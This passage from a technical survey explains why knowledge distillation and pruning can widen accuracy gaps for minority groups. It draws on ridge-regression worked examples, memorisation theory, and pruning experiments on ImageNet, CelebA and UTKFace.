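| Majority, irrelevant | 0.500 | 0 + 0.2500 = 0.2500 | 0.250 | 0 + 0.0625 = 0.0625 |
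| Minority, relevant | 0.500 | 0.2500 + 0.2500 = 0.5000 | 0.250 | 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.6250 |

The majority's error, the sum of the two majority rows, falls from 0.260 to 0.072, while the minority's error rises from 0.500 to 0.625. The average error over the test set, which is the usual measure, more than halves, from 0.284 to 0.128, but the gap between the groups grows from 0.240 to 0.553. Teacher and student have the same form, so all of that growth is a label effect.

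The irrelevant feature and the minority's feature have the same strength, and the shrinkage formula depends only on strength. Halving both coefficients again removes noise from the majority's predictions and signal from the minority's. The average improves if the minority makes up less than about 60% of the test set.

### Which directions get worse

Subtracting the teacher's error from the student's gives a general rule. For label noise of variance σ²,

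change in error = a(1 − a)² × [(2 + a)b² − (1 + a)σ²/λ]

The bracket determines the sign of the change in error. Distillation raises the error in a direction when b² is larger than a threshold between one half and two thirds of σ²/λ, and lowers it when b² is smaller. In the example σ²/λ is 1, so distillation raises the error along every feature with a coefficient of 1, including the one relevant to the majority.

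The factor a(1 − a)² determines how much a direction gains or loses. It is about 0.0001 at a strength of 100 and 0.125 at a strength of 1. It peaks at a = 1/3, where the strength is half of λ, and falls for weaker directions because the teacher has already lost most of their signal, so the student has little left to lose. The worst ten classes of ImageNet-LT look like an extreme case, since they had no accuracy to lose.

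In ridge regression, the best penalty for a single feature is known to be σ²/b², which helps explain the threshold. The minority's feature therefore already had its ideal penalty at λ = 1, while no penalty is too large for the irrelevant feature. Any further shrinkage could only help the majority and hurt the minority.

Lukasik and colleagues added a regression proof to the journal version of *Teacher's pet*. Like the worked example, it shows that harm is possible but not how often it happens.

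Mixing the original labels back in reduces both the minority's loss and the average's gain. With a mixing weight α on the teacher's predictions, the student keeps a fraction a × (1 − α(1 − a)), which equals a² at α = 1. At α = 0.5 the student keeps 0.375 in the weak directions. The majority's error is then 0.151, the minority's 0.531 and the average 0.189, so the minority loses a quarter of what it lost at α = 1. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) study weights outside the range from 0 to 1 in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*. A negative weight moves the student's targets away from the teacher's predictions, and by the formula the student then keeps more than the teacher did.

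### Distilling again and again

The classic analysis of this effect is by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They study kernel regression, which amounts to ridge regression on a very large and possibly infinite set of features. In each round, they set the penalty to whatever value brings the training error to a chosen tolerance, so the penalty changes from one round to the next. They prove that what remains of a weak direction shrinks relative to what remains of a strong one in every round that they can guarantee comes before the fit collapses. The fitted function depends on fewer and fewer directions, and eventually it collapses to zero.

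Extending the worked example to more rounds, with λ still at 1, gives the following errors.

| Rounds of distillation | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 0.260 | 0.500 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.625 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.883 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.939 | 0.105 |

The average improves, levels off and then gets worse, while the minority's error rises in every round. Someone choosing the number of rounds by the average would stop at two or three, with the minority's error at 0.78 or more.

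Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the average test accuracy of real networks. They trained ResNet and VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 through chains of more than ten distillation rounds, and ran each chain ten times. Accuracy on the original training labels dropped as the rounds went on. They did not break the results down by class, but the repeated distillation on CIFAR-100-LT produced a split like the one in the table above.

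### The same effect without a penalty

Stopping gradient descent early can shrink the coefficients even without a penalty, so the student again learns a fraction of the teacher's coefficient, which is itself a fraction of the true one. In linear regression with coefficients that start at zero, the fraction learned by time t in a direction of strength s is 1 − e^(−st), which corresponds to a in the ridge example. At t = 0.69, this fraction is about one half for s = 1 and practically 1 for s = 100, close to the fractions in that example.

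Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when the student has learned a strong direction as well as the teacher had at some point in its training, the student has learned strictly less of every weaker direction than the teacher had at that point. To check this outside linear regression, they trained a small network with cross-entropy on images of handwritten digits and tracked its first-layer weights along randomly chosen pairs of directions. In almost all pairs, the student favored the stronger direction more than the teacher had.

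They also use the theorem to suggest why an imperfect teacher harms its student. A teacher that still misclassifies many of its training examples may have stopped training before it learned some important direction, and distillation then shrinks that direction further. The teacher could plausibly have learned a direction badly if it matters only to a small group, though they did not test this.

### What soft labels contribute

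So far distillation looks like only extra shrinkage. Another body of theory attributes its benefit to the soft labels themselves. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that some inputs are ambiguous. A blurred photograph might be a cat with probability 0.7 and a fox with probability 0.3, and its one-hot label is a single random draw from those probabilities. Training on the probabilities themselves gives the same loss on average, and the paper proves that the variance is never higher than with one-hot labels. The two variances are equal only when the loss is the same for every class the input could belong to.

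Their test used two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, for which they could calculate the true class probabilities. They fitted logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability) to training sets of different sizes, 100 times per size. Training on the true probabilities gave clearly higher accuracy than training on one-hot labels on small training sets, and the advantage shrank as the sets grew.

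From this result alone, we would expect rare groups to gain the most from distillation, since they have the fewest examples. In the ridge example, the minority would gain if the teacher were perfect. If the student were trained on the true values with no noise, the variance would disappear, only one round of shrinkage would remain, and the minority's error would be 0.25 instead of 0.50. Distillation hurts the minority here because the teacher's predictions have already lost half of the minority's signal.

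Menon and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect teachers. The squared difference between the distillation loss and the loss on the whole population is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and giving the student more examples does not reduce it. The bound covers the whole population, but the same reasoning applied to one group suggests that a teacher with inaccurate probabilities for that group can cancel the benefit of soft labels there.

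A teacher's average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its probabilities. On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues distilled teachers of 8 to 56 layers into an 8-layer student. The teachers' test accuracy kept rising with depth, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, attribute the benefit of distillation to easier optimisation. They prove that in linear and logistic regression without a penalty, where the teacher uses all of the features and the student uses only some of them, the student reaches the same solution whether it trains on the labels or on the teacher's predictions. In linear regression, this is because a least-squares fit projects the labels onto the space that the features span. The student's space lies inside the teacher's,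 so projecting onto the teacher's space and then onto the student's gives the same point as projecting directly onto the student's.

Distillation changes the path to the solution. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one randomly drawn example at a time, takes noisier steps when the labels are noisy. The teacher's predictions remove that noise, so the distilled student is typically closer to the solution after the same number of steps. This advantage grows with the variance of the labels and disappears when the input fully determines the label.

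This fits the ridge formula, since λ = 0 gives a = 1 and a² = 1, so the second round of shrinkage does nothing. In the setting of Xie and colleagues, students fully trained on either kind of label are identical, so the label effect is zero and any change in the gap between teacher and student comes from the student's missing features. Mobahi and colleagues assume that the student has a penalty, which the student of Xie and colleagues lacks. The image classifiers in *Teacher's pet* are closer to the case with a penalty, because Lukasik and colleagues trained them with weight decay, a ridge penalty on a network's weights.

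### Would a larger penalty do the same?

If distillation harms the minority by shrinking the coefficients in weak directions, a larger ridge penalty should harm it too, even without a teacher. In the example, ridge regression with λ = 3, trained directly on the labels, does harm the minority. It keeps a quarter of the coefficient in the weak directions, as the distilled student does.

| Model | Majority | Minority | Average |
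|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 (teacher) | 0.260 | 0.500 | 0.284 |
| Distilled once, λ = 1 | 0.072 | 0.625 | 0.128 |
| Ridge, λ = 3 | 0.073 | 0.625 | 0.128 |
| Ridge, λ = 7.3 | 0.028 | 0.788 | 0.104 |
| Distilled twice, λ = 1 | 0.026 | 0.781 | 0.101 |

A penalty of 7.3 minimises the average error, so tuning ordinary ridge regression on average error would harm the minority more than one round of distillation does.

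Published theory is consistent with this example. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses ridge regression on data that mix several groups, and finds that the size of the penalty or the length of training can affect how much the model amplifies differences between them. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that outperform the weaker teachers that labelled their data. They prove that in ridge regression a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too small, and λ = 1 was far too small for the majority in the example.

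Distillation is not quite the same as using a larger penalty. Mobahi and colleagues show that self-distillation is equivalent to a single ridge regression with altered strengths. In the example, one round cuts the strength of 1 to 0.33 and the strength of 100 to 49.75, so the weak directions lose two thirds of their strength and the strong one loses only half. A single larger penalty cannot reproduce that exactly, which is why two rounds of distillation do slightly better for both groups than the best single penalty.

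Early stopping, in the sense of accepting a higher training error, amounts to raising the penalty. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 3 cuts what remains of a weak direction, relative to the strong one, from 0.51 to 0.26, and one round of distillation also cuts it to 0.26. Mobahi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that early stopping in this sense does the opposite of distillation. Nagarajan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that under gradient descent distillation amplifies the effect of early stopping.

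The experiments on real networks are less clear. Mobahi and colleagues recorded the training loss after each round of distillation, then trained new networks on the original labels until they reached the same losses. Test accuracy differed between the two sets, so early stopping did not have the same effect as distillation in those networks. They compared only average accuracy.

The objection matters for subgroup gaps because the label effect includes any extra regularisation that distillation brings. Separating that regularisation from the rest of the label effect would require a one-hot baseline with stronger weight decay or a shorter training run, tuned until its average accuracy matched the student's. If that baseline lost as much accuracy on the rare classes as the student did, the harm would come from regularisation in general.

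### What the regression leaves out

The directions in ridge regression are fixed before training starts, whereas a neural network learns its features. If a rare bird shares its wing pattern with a common one, a network that has learned a general feature for wing patterns can classify the rare bird through a strong direction. Distillation might also change which features the student learns, which the formula for a cannot represent. Mobahi and colleagues point out that very wide networks behave approximately like kernel regression, but that the approximation may fail for networks of realistic width.

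The ridge student also has every feature its teacher has, so limited capacity plays no role in this example. A smaller student could lose the minority's feature altogether, whichever labels it trained on. The example also has no spurious correlations, which *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds to a related regression model.

Finally, higher squared error does not always mean lower accuracy. Shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor leaves its answers unchanged. Shrinkage changes an answer only when the true class's score shrinks enough, relative to the others, for another class to overtake it. A rare class that resembles a common one is vulnerable to this, because the features that separate the two may be weak while the features they share are strong. A rare class unlike anything else in the data could lose most of its score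 and still have the highest one.

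## Pruning image classifiers on ImageNet and CelebA

A pruned network trains on the same one-hot labels as an unpruned one, so a teacher cannot cause any change in its subgroup gaps. Pruning experiments therefore show how losing capacity affects these gaps, although some pruning methods also lengthen training, which can change accuracy even if no weights are removed.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of deleting weights from the effect of longer training. Their method repeatedly deletes the smallest weights and retrains, so the sparsest networks train for many times as long as the original. They also trained VGG-16 on the same long schedules without deleting any weights. On CIFAR-10, the unpruned network was just as accurate as the pruned network on the same schedule whenever the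 pruned network kept more than 1% of its weights.

Hooker and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by pruning gradually within a training run of fixed length, about 90 passes through the data for ImageNet. But they tuned the pruning schedule for the highest average accuracy, so the settings may favor average accuracy over accuracy on small groups.

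### Which ImageNet classes change

Hooker and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks from random starting points at each sparsity level, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They tested each class in these steps:

1. For each network, subtract its overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class. This gives 30 numbers for the unpruned networks and 30 for the pruned ones.
2. Compare the two sets with Welch's t-test, which estimates how likely a difference this large would be if the two sets had the same true mean. It allows one set to vary more than the other.
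3. Flag the class if that probability is 0.05 or less.

The last column of the table below gives the number of test images, out of 50,000, for which the most common answer among the 30 networks changed.

| Networks | Average accuracy | Classes flagged | Images with a new majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
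| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, the test would flag about 50 classes by chance. So the counts of 58 and 68 are weak evidence of an uneven effect, but the counts at 50% sparsity and above are far higher than chance would produce.

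Some of the 637 classes flagged at 90% sparsity gained accuracy relative to the average, and the rest lost it. Average accuracy fell by 4.08 points, so a class that fell from 98% to 96% counts as a relative gain of 2.08 points. Hooker and colleagues report that the average relative loss was far larger than the average relative gain. Every ImageNet class has 50 test images, so the relative changes of all 1,000 classes sum to zero, and larger losses must fall on fewer classes. Pruning therefore probably hurt well under 637 classes more than average.

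The number of flagged classes also depends on how many networks are trained per setting. Thirty can be enough to detect shifts too small to matter in practice, and with 300, more classes would be flagged at the same sparsity.

For wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the test flagged two of the ten classes at 90% sparsity, none at 70%, and one at each lower level. Average accuracy fell only from 94.53% to 94.14%. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a network of this size still has enough weights for ten classes after pruning.

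### Fewer weights or fewer bits

The last three rows of the table cover quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Hooker and colleagues trained networks with 32-bit weights and converted them afterwards. They conclude that quantisation harms classes less unevenly than pruning does, because the two 8-bit methods affected 119 and 144 classes, while pruning to 90% sparsity affected 637.

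That conclusion depends on whether we compare the methods at equal storage or at equal average accuracy. Weights of 8 bits need a quarter of the original storage, as does a network with 75% sparsity if we ignore the space needed to record which weights remain. At 70%, the closest sparsity in the table, pruning affected 372 classes, so quantisation looks better at equal storage. But the fixed-point 8-bit networks and the networks at 30% sparsity had the same average accuracy, 76.46%, and the test flagged 119 classes for the quantised networks and 68 for the pruned ones.

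### Images that pruned networks answer differently

Hooker and colleagues call an image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common prediction among the 30 unpruned ones. The definition does not use the true label, so the prediction may have changed from right to wrong, wrong to right, or one wrong class to another. At 90% sparsity, PIEs made up 10.27% of the test images in ImageNet, 2.16% in CIFAR-10 and 16.17% in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

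The most common prediction for some of these images would probably have changed without any pruning. Storing weights in 16 bits lowered average accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet the most common prediction changed for 2,019 images, more than with pruning to 30% sparsity. If 30 networks split almost evenly between two answers for an image, another 30 can easily favor the other answer. Such near-ties may account for a good part of the 5,136 PIEs at 90% sparsity.

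PIEs are hard for unpruned networks too. On the ImageNet PIEs found at 90% sparsity, the unpruned networks were right 39.81% of the time, compared with 81.20% on the other images. This gap is partly due to how PIEs are defined, since pruning is unlikely to change the majority answer on an image that nearly every unpruned network classifies correctly.

To find out what PIEs look like, Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 ImageNet images to 85 volunteers, who did not know which images were PIEs.

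| Volunteers' judgement | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, or the image is inadequate to support it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| The image shows several objects, so several labels could fit | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| The image requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| The image is corrupted, for example by blur or overlaid text | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| The image is an abstract depiction, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |

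Many PIEs are thus ambiguous or mislabelled images, unrelated to any minority group. If a photograph of a canoe and its paddle is labelled "paddle", a pruned network that switches its answer to "canoe" loses accuracy on the benchmark, though a person would not consider the new answer wrong. But about four fifths of the PIEs had adequate labels, so wrong labels explain only a small part of the changes in predictions.

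The gap between PIEs and other images in how often they require fine distinctions may be smaller than it looks. Volunteers judged whether three labels displayed with each image were close in meaning. In the paper's illustrations of PIEs, these are the true label and the majority answers of the unpruned and the pruned networks. If the volunteers saw the same three, the two majority answers were identical for every image that was not a PIE and usually matched the true label too, so the volunteers usually had nothing to distinguish.

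Pruned networks also lose more accuracy on images unlike their training data. Hooker and colleagues tested them on ImageNet photographs with artificial damage. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4 points on undamaged images, 5 points on images with altered brightness, and 17 points (from 42.23% to 25.29%) on images with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels).

### Hair colour in CelebA

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied demographic groups rather than classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA to predict whether a person has blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered average accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%.

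The false positive rate is the share of people without blond hair whom the network classifies as blond, and the false negative rate is the share of blond people whom it classifies as not blond. The paper's main result is that the false positive rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women relative to the unpruned networks. The baseline rates for men and women, which the paper gives in an appendix, are very different.

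| Group and measure | Unpruned | 95% sparsity | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, false positive rate | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 | 49.54% |
| Women, false positive rate | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 | 6.32% |
| Men, false negative rate | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 | 8.41% |
| Women, false negative rate | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 | 40.30% |
| Men, overall error | 2.37% | 2.95% | 0.58 | 24.49% |
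| Women, overall error | 7.15% | 8.92% | 1.77 | 24.67% |

Whether pruning hurts men or women more depends on the measure. The false positive rate rose more for men and the false negative rate more for women, both in percentage points and in proportion. Overall error rose by almost the same proportion for both groups, but by three times as many points for women. The accuracy gap, the measure used for distillation, widened by 1.19 points, from 4.78 to 5.97, with lower accuracy for women.

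Hooker and colleagues link men's higher false positive rate to the scarcity of blond men in the training data, but false positives are errors on men without blond hair, who are plentiful. Errors on blond men are false negatives. Scarcity probably does explain why the unpruned networks missed 62.65% of blond men. However, pruning lowered accuracy by 5.27 points on blond men and 7.69 points on blond women, although blond women are about 16 times as common in the training data. The accuracy gap between the two groups therefore narrowed slightly, from 43.6 to 41.1 points.

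Judging by the error rates in the table, about 2.3% of the men and 20% of the women in the test set are blond. For every 1,000 men, pruning added about six errors, of which four or five were men wrongly classified as blond and one was a blond man classified as not blond. For every 1,000 women, it added about 18 errors, of which 16 were blond women classified as not blond. By the same estimate, the test set contains only about 180 blond men, so their 5.27-point loss amounts to nine or ten more misclassified photographs.

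Nearly all of the extra false positives among men came from older men, whose rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%. The rate for young men rose only from 0.81% to 0.86%. Heavily pruned networks might confuse grey or white hair with blond, though the paper does not test this. Its separate figures for young and older women do not help settle the question, because they repeat the figures for young and older people of both sexes.

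The paper's most consistent evidence that a less common group loses more accuracy is its comparison by age. Older people make up only about 23% of the test set. Their overall error rose from 5.73% to 7.78%, while young people's rose from 5.17% to 6.23%. Older people also had larger absolute and relative increases in both false positives and false negatives.

A sparsity of 95% is extreme, and at 50% the pruned networks were slightly more accurate on average than the unpruned ones. Hooker and colleagues report that pruning affected groups unevenly at every level they tried, but *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a later finding that moderate pruning need not increase bias.

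### Ranking images for an audit

In the CelebA paper, Hooker and colleagues use a broader name for PIEs, compression identified exemplars (CIEs), because quantisation produces them too. They also add a graded measure to handle images on which the networks are closely split. For each image, they count how many of the 30 networks give each answer before and after compression, then add up the differences in the counts.

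Suppose 16 of 30 unpruned networks and 14 of 30 pruned networks classify a photograph as "blond". The majority label changes, but the counts for "blond" and "not blond" each differ by only 2, for a total of 4. If all 30 unpruned networks but only 17 pruned ones classify another photograph as "blond", the majority label stays the same, but the total is 26. The graded version ranks the second photograph far above the first, which seems right, since pruning has clearly affected the second.

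Hooker and colleagues propose using this ranking to choose images for human review, because it needs no annotations of sex or age. Attributes that are rare in the training data were over-represented among the highest-ranked images. An auditor would still have to sort out the ambiguous and mislabelled images.

### Spare capacity and the long tail

Deleting 90% of a network's weights lowers its ImageNet accuracy by only 4 points, and the losses concentrate on unusual images. Hooker and colleagues infer that an unpruned network uses most of its capacity to represent rare and atypical examples, though they did not measure what the deleted weights had stored. On this account, common patterns need few weights and survive pruning, while pruning removes the weights that rare examples depend on. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so the rare examples there must be rare kinds of image within classes.

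Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why a good learner would use its capacity this way. The theory treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles, a few common and most rare. Some subpopulations appear exactly once in the training set. If the learner cannot infer such an example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label or get it wrong.

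Memorising an example helps if its subpopulation makes up around one in n examples, because new members are then likely to turn up, but not if the subpopulation is so rare that it will almost never appear again. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds to reach the lowest error. The same applies to isolated examples that may be mislabelled, as long as the given label is still the most likely one.

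The theory also predicts which groups lose most when a learner can memorise less. Feldman considers a problem with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the nth most common is 1/n as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 training examples, a new example has about a 3.7% chance of coming from a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training. With 10,000, the chance is about 8.8%.

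A learner that memorises fully gets these examples right. A blind guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so if memorising raises a limited learner's chance of being right by at most 0.5, that learner is right at most 60% of the time and loses at least 0.4 per example. That comes to 1.5 points (0.4 × 3.7%) with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points (0.4 × 8.8%) with 10,000. If two groups of these sizes share one training set, the limited learner loses more than twice as much accuracy on the smaller group. Variety also matters, since the loss is 3.1 points for a group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations.

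### Evidence for the memorisation account

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images with the memorisation score described earlier. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100 and looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image.

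Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in these pairs and trained again. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.06% to 73.52%. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, which exaggerates the benefit of memorising. However, over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those were images that only looked alike. Feldman and Zhang did not compress any networks, but they predicted that compression would hurt under-represented subpopulations more because it limits memorisation.

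*How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) reports a direct test of the link between disease frequency and the effect of pruning, using two collections of chest X-rays in which some diseases are much rarer than others. Performance was measured by average precision, which is high when a network ranks patients with a disease above those without it. Averaged over diseases, it did not fall significantly until sparsity reached 65% in one collection and 60% in the other.

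Rarer diseases tended to lose a fifth of their average precision at lower sparsity. The rank correlations between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which this happened were 0.61 and 0.93. Rarer diseases also tended to lose more by 95% sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections. These losses are relative, so they may overstate the effect if rare diseases start with lower scores.

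### Where the account is incomplete

If a network also uses capacity to memorise mislabelled examples, pruning should sometimes help. Jin and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 15% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images and pruned VGG-16 networks to the sparsity that worked best. Test accuracy improved over the unpruned network by 5.2% with the fewest wrong labels and 34.6% with the most. The unpruned network's training loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on mislabelled images than on the others, and pruning widened that difference to between 1.38 and 2.97. The pruned networks largely stopped fitting the wrong labels but still fitted the correct ones much better.

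Larger networks do not always memorise more. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik and colleagues found that the average memorisation score on CIFAR-100 rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Deeper networks already fit nearly all their training images, so they improve mainly on images left out of training, which lowers the score. On ImageNet, where networks do not fit every training image, average memorisation kept rising with size. The extra images that larger networks memorise are often ambiguous or mislabelled, so pruning a very large network may remove memorised labels that were of little use.

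Storing arbitrary labels takes capacity. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that each doubling of the training set required about a third more width. But the networks memorised larger sets in fewer passes through the data, even when the images were random pixels, so a network evidently does not store each example in a separate set of weights.

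*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. The theory predicts the greatest harm for subpopulations that appear about once in the training set, but CelebA's roughly 163,000 training images include about 1,400 of blond men (0.85%). Unusual photographs of blond men might still be one-offs, but the group as a whole is too common to fall in the part of the long tail that the theory describes. A rival explanation starts from the gradients that each group produces during training.

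## Pruned face classifiers: which groups lose, and when none does

A group's gradient measures how its loss would change if the weights moved slightly, and pruning moves the weights. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this connection to explain why some groups lose more accuracy than others. The paper works mainly with UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 face photographs labeled with age, sex and ethnicity. About 42% of the faces are labeled White, 19% Black, 15% Asian, 15% Indian and 7% "Others".

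A ResNet-18 was trained to classify ethnicity and then pruned by magnitude, with results averaged over ten runs. As sparsity rose, accuracy on White faces held steady and then increased. Accuracy on the Others group started much lower and fell sharply.

In this experiment, ethnicity is both the label the network predicts and the attribute that defines the groups. A network that predicts "White" more often when it is uncertain will become more accurate on White faces and less accurate on the rest, so class imbalance alone may explain the result.

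Hashemizadeh and colleagues pruned MobileNet-V2 networks for two tasks on the same photographs, classifying ethnicity and sex. After pruning, they continued training for 45 passes through the data. The table gives each group's test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Group | Ethnicity task, unpruned | 85% sparsity | 90% | 92.5% | Sex task, unpruned | 92.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 94.2 | 90.5 |
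| Black | 87.9 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Asian | 88.5 | 86.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 89.5 | 85.1 |
| Indian | 80.7 | 74.9 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 93.2 | 91.0 |
| Others | 29.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 89.5 | 87.3 |

Group size does not predict the losses here. On the ethnicity task at 92.5% sparsity, Indian faces lost 6.9 points and Asian faces 3.9, although the two groups are equally common. The Others group lost 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs, but the unpruned network classified only 29.2% of its faces correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among five classes. On the sex task, where the network does not have to predict ethnicity, White faces lost 3.7 points and Others 2.2.

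### A bound on each group's added loss

The explanation that Tran and colleagues propose starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Let θ be the list of all the weights in the unpruned network, and d the change that pruning makes to that list. For each deleted weight, d contains minus that weight's value, and it contains zero everywhere else. Its length ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights. If J is the network's average loss on one group, then

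J(θ + d) − J(θ) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the group's loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights move. The approximation has an error of order ‖d‖³, which is negligible only if d is small.

The product g·d is largest when d points in the same direction as g, and it then equals ‖g‖ × ‖d‖. Likewise, dᵀHd is at most λ × ‖d‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Apart from the small error, this gives

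added loss ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ + ½ λ × ‖d‖²

The gradient term depends on how steep the group's loss is at the unpruned weights. If those weights were the best possible ones for the group, the slope would be zero and a small change would barely raise its loss. The curvature term covers the loss added as the weights move further away, even if the slope starts at zero. The distance ‖d‖ is the same for every group because they all share one network, so the groups' bounds differ only through ‖g‖ and λ. Deleting more weights increases ‖d‖ and so raises every group's bound.

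Curvature is linked to the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. For a classifier with two answers, let p be the probability that the network gives to one of them and y the label, which is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Tran and colleagues prove that λ is at most the group's average of

p(1 − p) × (sensitivity of the output to the weights)² + |p − y| × (curvature of the output)

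The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, where p = 0.5, and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With equal sensitivity, an image on the boundary therefore adds about 25 times as much as one classified with 99% confidence. A small change in the weights can push an image near the boundary across it, but hardly affects one far away. In their experiments, groups closer to the boundary had larger eigenvalues and lower accuracy, and groups with larger eigenvalues also had larger gradients.

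### Why small groups have larger gradients

Training lowers the average loss, and it settles where the gradient of that average is zero. The overall gradient is the average of the group gradients, weighted by each group's share of the data. If the majority makes up 90% and the minority 10%, then

0.9 × g(majority) + 0.1 × g(minority) = 0

so g(minority) = −9 × g(majority). The minority's gradient is nine times as long and points in the opposite direction. The weights have settled at a compromise, from which a small step that raises the majority's loss by 1 unit lowers the minority's by 9.

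A group can also have a large gradient because the network often misclassifies it, however many examples it has. Tran and colleagues show that the length of a group's gradient is at most the average, over the group's examples, of the prediction error times the sensitivity of the output to the weights.

To test the effect of group size, they trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of UTKFace in which one group's photographs appeared up to 20 times as often. Male faces started with a larger gradient than female faces, although the two groups are about equally common. With enough extra copies, the male gradient became smaller than the female gradient. The same happened with three of the nine age groups.

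### Where the bound stops explaining

An upper bound limits the harm to a group without showing that the harm occurs. Suppose the gradients have lengths 0.9 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, λ is 0.4 for both, and pruning moves the weights by a distance of 0.5. The bounds on the added loss are then 0.50 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority. But if pruning moves the weights directly against the minority's gradient, the minority's loss falls by at least 0.40, while the majority's rises by at most 0.10. The argument does not determine which way magnitude pruning moves the weights relative to either gradient.

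The proof about group size also covers only two groups. With three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, gradients of 3, −5 and 0 along a single direction cancel exactly when weighted by group size (1.5 − 1.5 + 0), and the smallest group has no gradient. UTKFace has five ethnic groups, so only the experiments support the link between size and gradient there. Tran and colleagues also used weight decay, which adds its own small gradient, so the group gradients do not cancel exactly.

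Unequal accuracy losses after pruning are harder to explain when the unpruned network fits its training data perfectly. If it gives the correct answer a probability near 1 on every training image, p − y and p(1 − p) are both near zero, so the gradient and the curvature should be small for every group. On the ethnicity task, the unpruned MobileNet of Hashemizadeh and colleagues had at least 99.5% training accuracy in all five groups. Yet at 92.5% sparsity, its training accuracy was 69.4% on Others and 96% to 98% on the other groups.

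High accuracy does not guarantee high confidence, so the gradients may not have been tiny. The likelier reason is that deleting more than nine tenths of the weights is too large a change for the approximation, and the error it leaves out dominates. The argument may still work if applied to each step of gradual pruning. After the early steps, the network no longer fits every photograph, so the groups' gradients can differ again before the next deletion. That would fit the plots of Tran and colleagues, in which the Others group had very large gradients at high sparsity.

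### Why the bound does not cover distillation

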